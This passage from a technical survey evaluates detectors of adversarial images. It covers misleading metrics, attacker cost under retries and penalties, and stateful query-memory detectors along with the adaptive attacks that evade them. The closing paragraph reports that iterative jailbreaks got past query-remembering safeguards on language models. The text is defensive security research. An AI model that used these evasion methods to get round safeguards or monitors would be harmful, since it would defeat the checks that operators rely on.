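| True positive rate at 1% false positives | 1% |
| SR@5 (attack success at 5% false positives) | 96% |
| Robust accuracy with detection at 5% false positives | At most 4% |

If the defender can tolerate rejecting at most 5% of clean images, the threshold has to be 0.8. At that threshold the detector catches 4% of attacks, fewer than it would catch by rejecting 5% of images at random. The AUC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no defender would use.

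Accuracy can be just as misleading. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector is 60% accurate if it catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or if it catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggested always reporting the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

Unlike the true positive rate, success at N% false positives (SR@N) also depends on whether the attack fooled the classifier. If the classifier still gave the correct label to 300 of the 960 altered images that pass the detector, the true positive rate would stay at 4%, but SR@5 would fall from 96% to 66%.

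Robust accuracy with detection also counts errors on clean images, which makes it the best single number for comparing a detector with a robust classifier. If a paper doesn't report it, the reader can get a lower bound by subtracting Tramèr's sum of classifier errors, false positives and missed attacks from 100%. If the classifier in the example mislabels 5% of clean images, the sum at a threshold of 0.6 is 5% + 10% + 20% = 35%. Robust accuracy against this attack is then at least 65%, and at most 80% because 20% of the attacks get through. At a threshold of 0.8, the sum is 106%, which gives no useful bound. An AUC alone doesn't give a useful bound either, because it doesn't show the error rates at any particular threshold.

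Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results for their verifier on SVHN show the same problem with the AUC. The AUCs were fairly close, at 0.81 against PGD and 0.72 against the L2 attack, but at a 1% false positive rate the verifier caught 25% of the PGD attacks and only 1.6% of the L2 attacks. At the thresholds the system uses, it rejected about 5% of both the L2 attacks and the clean images, so it did no better against these attacks than rejecting images at random.

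### Three evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that applies simple classifiers to image features. Its main tests use the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. These attacks target image classifiers without taking the detector into account, so the results apply to a zero-knowledge attacker. The evaluation includes attacks that were missing from the detector's training data, but it still needs an attack designed to evade the detector. The paper lists accuracy, F1 and AUC as its measures, none of which gives the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

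Hasanebrahimi and colleagues called an AUC of 0.51 robust, but they did attack GeoDetect and the underlying model jointly. For ordinary attacks, they also report what share of clean images a detector must reject to catch 95% of adversarial ones. On ImageNet, with the ALBEF model and one of the attacks, the local intrinsic dimensionality detector had to reject 29% of clean images, despite an AUC of 0.92. Their main table of adaptive attacks gives only AUCs, which don't show how many attacks would get through at a usable threshold.

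The evaluation of the verifier comes closest to the full procedure. Vashagh and Razavi-Far state the budgets, attack each detector directly, check that every adversarial image stays within the limit, and report true positive rates at false positive rates of 1% and 5%. They also repeat the main experiments with three random seeds and publish their code. However, each attack tries only one wrong label.

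They don't report robust accuracy with detection, but we can estimate it from their figures. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabeled 7% of clean images, the system rejected 5.6% of clean images, and 57% of successful PGD attacks got past the verifier. These errors add up to about 70%, so robust accuracy against this attack is at least 30%. It can't be much above 40%, since most attacks on correctly labeled images succeeded undetected. The best ordinary classifier in Tramèr's 2022 comparison reached 59% at a larger budget, 10/255 instead of 8/255, without rejecting any images.

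## What an imperfect detector is worth when attackers can try again

A detection rate of 95% applies to a single attempt. An attacker who can submit 20 altered images has 20 chances to get one through, and systems differ widely in how many attempts they allow.

Suppose an attempt succeeds unseen with probability $q$, and the system detects it with probability $d$. In the remaining cases, the attempt fails without an alarm, for example because the classifier still returns the correct label. If detection has no consequences and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

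$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.05$ and $k = 20$, this is 64%.

Now suppose the first detection ends the attacker's access. The attacker can continue only until the first success or the first detection, so the chance of success is at most

$$q + (1-q-d)\,q + (1-q-d)^2\,q + \dots = \frac{q}{q+d}$$

An attempt that fails without an alarm costs the attacker nothing here, so a low success rate per try offers little protection if the detection rate is low too:

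| Success per try ($q$) | Detection per try ($d$) | Chance of success per identity | Average identities needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 20 |
| 5% | 45% | 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 10 |

An attacker with 20 identities, each with a 5% chance of success, is back to a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The detector's value therefore depends on what happens after a detection and how much a new identity costs. If an account costs $1, the attacker in the first row spends $20 on average. If each account requires a verified identity that costs $200 to fake, the average rises to $4,000, and an attack worth $500 is no longer profitable.

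### What detection triggers

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, compares two systems at opposite extremes of how easily an attacker can retry. At a guarded entrance with face recognition, an intruder wearing specially patterned glasses risks arrest on the first failure. An attacker facing a fake-image detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones pass. A fake that passes may then be more credible than if no detector existed.

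Most attacks that work only by querying a system ignore such consequences. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied filters for prohibited content, where every query that the filter flags may lead to a suspended account. They measure the attacker's cost as

$$Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

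where $Q$ counts queries, $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In their ImageNet tests, at least half of the queries from each standard attack would have been flagged. The most economical attack needed 328 queries, 244 of them flagged. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs a $1 account, the flags account for $244 of a total of $244.33.

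Attackers can adapt to this penalty as well. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to search mostly on the side of the decision boundary that raises no flags, which reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One version needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries, so it would be worthwhile only where the penalty for each flag is very high. They also evaded a commercial filter for sexual images, with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the standard attack. Penalizing each detection is thus useful, but the number of detections per successful attack isn't fixed.

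### Repeated attempts and reused successes

Real attempts are rarely independent. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues ran an attack on 200 images and succeeded on 21% of them. Nine more runs from new random starting points raised the total to 39%. If every run had an independent 21% chance of succeeding on each image, the total after ten runs would have been $1 - 0.79^{10}$, or about 91%. Some images resist a given attack however often it restarts, which helps the defender if the attacker needs one particular image. An attacker who can use any of several images will choose an easy one. Attackers can also use the answers to earlier attempts to make later ones more likely to succeed.

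The model also stops at the first success, while an attacker can often reuse a working example. Goodfellow considers an attacker who submits ordinary CIFAR-10 test images to a classifier with a 2% error rate. The attacker needs 50 tries on average to find a misclassified image. If they then repeat that image for the rest of 10,000 submissions, the classifier is wrong 99.51% of the time. Keeping this figure to 5% would require an original error rate of about 0.01%. A detector that rejects some of the mistakes makes the first one harder to find, but doesn't stop the attacker from reusing it.

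Randomizing predictions doesn't solve this, since a random classifier may err when someone resubmits the same image. Goodfellow suggests systems that keep changing after deployment. His simplest example remembers every input and refuses to classify it a second time. He offers it only as an illustration, because an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and legitimate users often submit the same input, such as an e-mail sent to many people.

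An attacker with a copy of the system can do all the retrying offline. The defender then sees only the final submission, which may succeed almost every time, and limits on queries or accounts don't affect the search. A copy trained on similar data can be enough, as the attack on MagNet showed. A low error rate may still help in some settings. At the guarded entrance, for example, attackers testing offline may find that the glasses work for only a few faces, and they then have to recruit someone with one of those faces.

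### False alarms limit the response

Severe penalties for setting off a detector, such as closing the user's account, work only if most alarms are real. Suppose a service receives 100 attacks among a million clean inputs, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 real alarms and 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Closing an account at every alarm would punish users for about 110 clean inputs for each attack caught. Reviewing the alarms by hand, at two minutes each, would take 336 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

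A service can instead wait for several alarms from the same account before closing it. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a user who submits 20 clean images has an 18% chance of at least one alarm but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. However, with $q = 0.05$ and $d = 0.95$, closing the account at the third alarm instead of the first also raises the attacker's chance of success per account from 5% to 14%. In practice, false alarms cluster, because a user whose images look unusual to the detector will probably keep sending similar ones.

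How often attacks occur also determines whether a defense that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs is worth using. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a hardened classifier that outperforms an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies when all mistakes are equally harmful. At 100 attacks per million inputs, the same classifier would be worthwhile only if a mistake under attack did roughly 760 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

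### When imperfect detection helps

Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies often use statistical malware detectors while assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them. Such a detector may target known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or send suspicious files to the right expert. It can also be useful if the properties it checks are hard for the attacker to change. Spam filters have never been perfect either, but blocking a trick spammers currently use is useful even if they eventually find another.

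Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to detect the attack. A detector that catches half of all attempts will catch at least one of ten independent attempts 99.9% of the time. A single detection can reveal an attack in progress, supply examples for retraining and give staff time to respond, if the real alarms stand out from the false ones.

Published detection rates may not apply to real attackers, which is the case against relying on such detectors. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. Spammers design images from scratch, and people who stream pirated films crop them or film a television screen. To show how little protection carries over to visible changes, Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest MNIST defense of the time by drawing a random line across each digit. The digits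 stayed readable, and it took a median of only six queries to find one that the classifier got wrong.

Penalties can't compensate for a detector that an attacker can evade at will. If $d$ falls to zero, $q/(q+d)$ is 100% for any positive $q$, and the attacker needs only one identity. This is roughly what happened to the log-odds test under logit matching. The argument for imperfect detection is therefore convincing when attackers can't copy the system and failed attempts are heavily penalized, but the detection rate must be measured against attacks designed to evade the detector.

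### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Some detectors flag repeated attempts. An attacker without a copy of the classifier usually sends thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing a compressed description of each user's queries. If a new query is too close on average to the 50 most similar stored queries, the service closes the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

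A standard attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, or one every 51 queries, which is about the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. The attacker would have needed roughly 288 accounts for one adversarial example. The best adaptive attack disguised each query and succeeded 76% of the time, with an average of 97 detections. Chen and colleagues also estimated that if an attacker somehow knew when detection was near and flushed the memory with random queries each time, the fees would rise from about $20 to about $1,500.

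They acknowledged that the method can't detect attacks prepared on a local copy of the classifier. It also doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake, since a classifier with 92% accuracy mislabels about one in 13 ordinary images.

An attacker can also learn how the detector works from its rejections. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced an attack called OARS, which uses rejections to learn how far apart its queries must be to avoid being rejected. Hooda reports in *Is Attack Detection A Viable Defense For Adversarial Machine Learning?* that the best version of OARS succeeded at least 99% of the time for every dataset and defense tested. A service can reveal less by delaying its response. In one scheme that Chen and colleagues considered, delayed bans would give the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, reducing the number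 of accounts needed from 97 to about 88.

A looser definition of "too similar" catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues analyzed this trade-off by deriving upper limits on detection rates in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). Papers on three newer detectors reported that OARS never succeeded against them, but Ali and colleagues bypassed all three to varying degrees. An ordinary attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against one, and 67.5% against another after four restarts.

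The third, AdvQDet, was the detector in the restart experiment that ended at 39%. The attack kept the center of the image and gave it a new border for every query. Randomly cropping the input cut the attack's success rate to 21.5%. But AdvQDet sometimes mistook naturally similar images for attacks. On a collection of German traffic signs, it raised false alarms for 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs at one threshold and 72.6% at a stricter one.

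*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a randomized attack that Blacklight, a detector with a memory shared by all users, never flagged on ImageNet. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) added a second check to stateful detection, which tests whether the classifier's probabilities follow a pattern over time, as they do when each query depends on earlier answers. This should avoid flagging similar but harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, which caused most of Blacklight's false alarms.

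Lee and colleagues report an average true positive rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.91 and 0.42 for Blacklight on ImageNet. However, they define the false positive rate in this test as the share of flagged queries that were clean, which depends on how common attacks are. If each test mixed 50 attack queries with 7,000 clean ones, as the description suggests, a rate of 0.06 means about three false alarms. With 100 attack queries per million clean ones, the same detector would raise roughly 450 false alarms, more than 80% of all its alarms. OARS never succeeded against the first stage of this detector within 50,000 queries, but the three detectors that Ali and colleagues bypassed had also withstood OARS.

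Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that when language-model safeguards remembered queries, the success rates of two standard attacks fell from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. But adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time, and the share of harmless traffic blocked rose from 0.35% to 3.5%.
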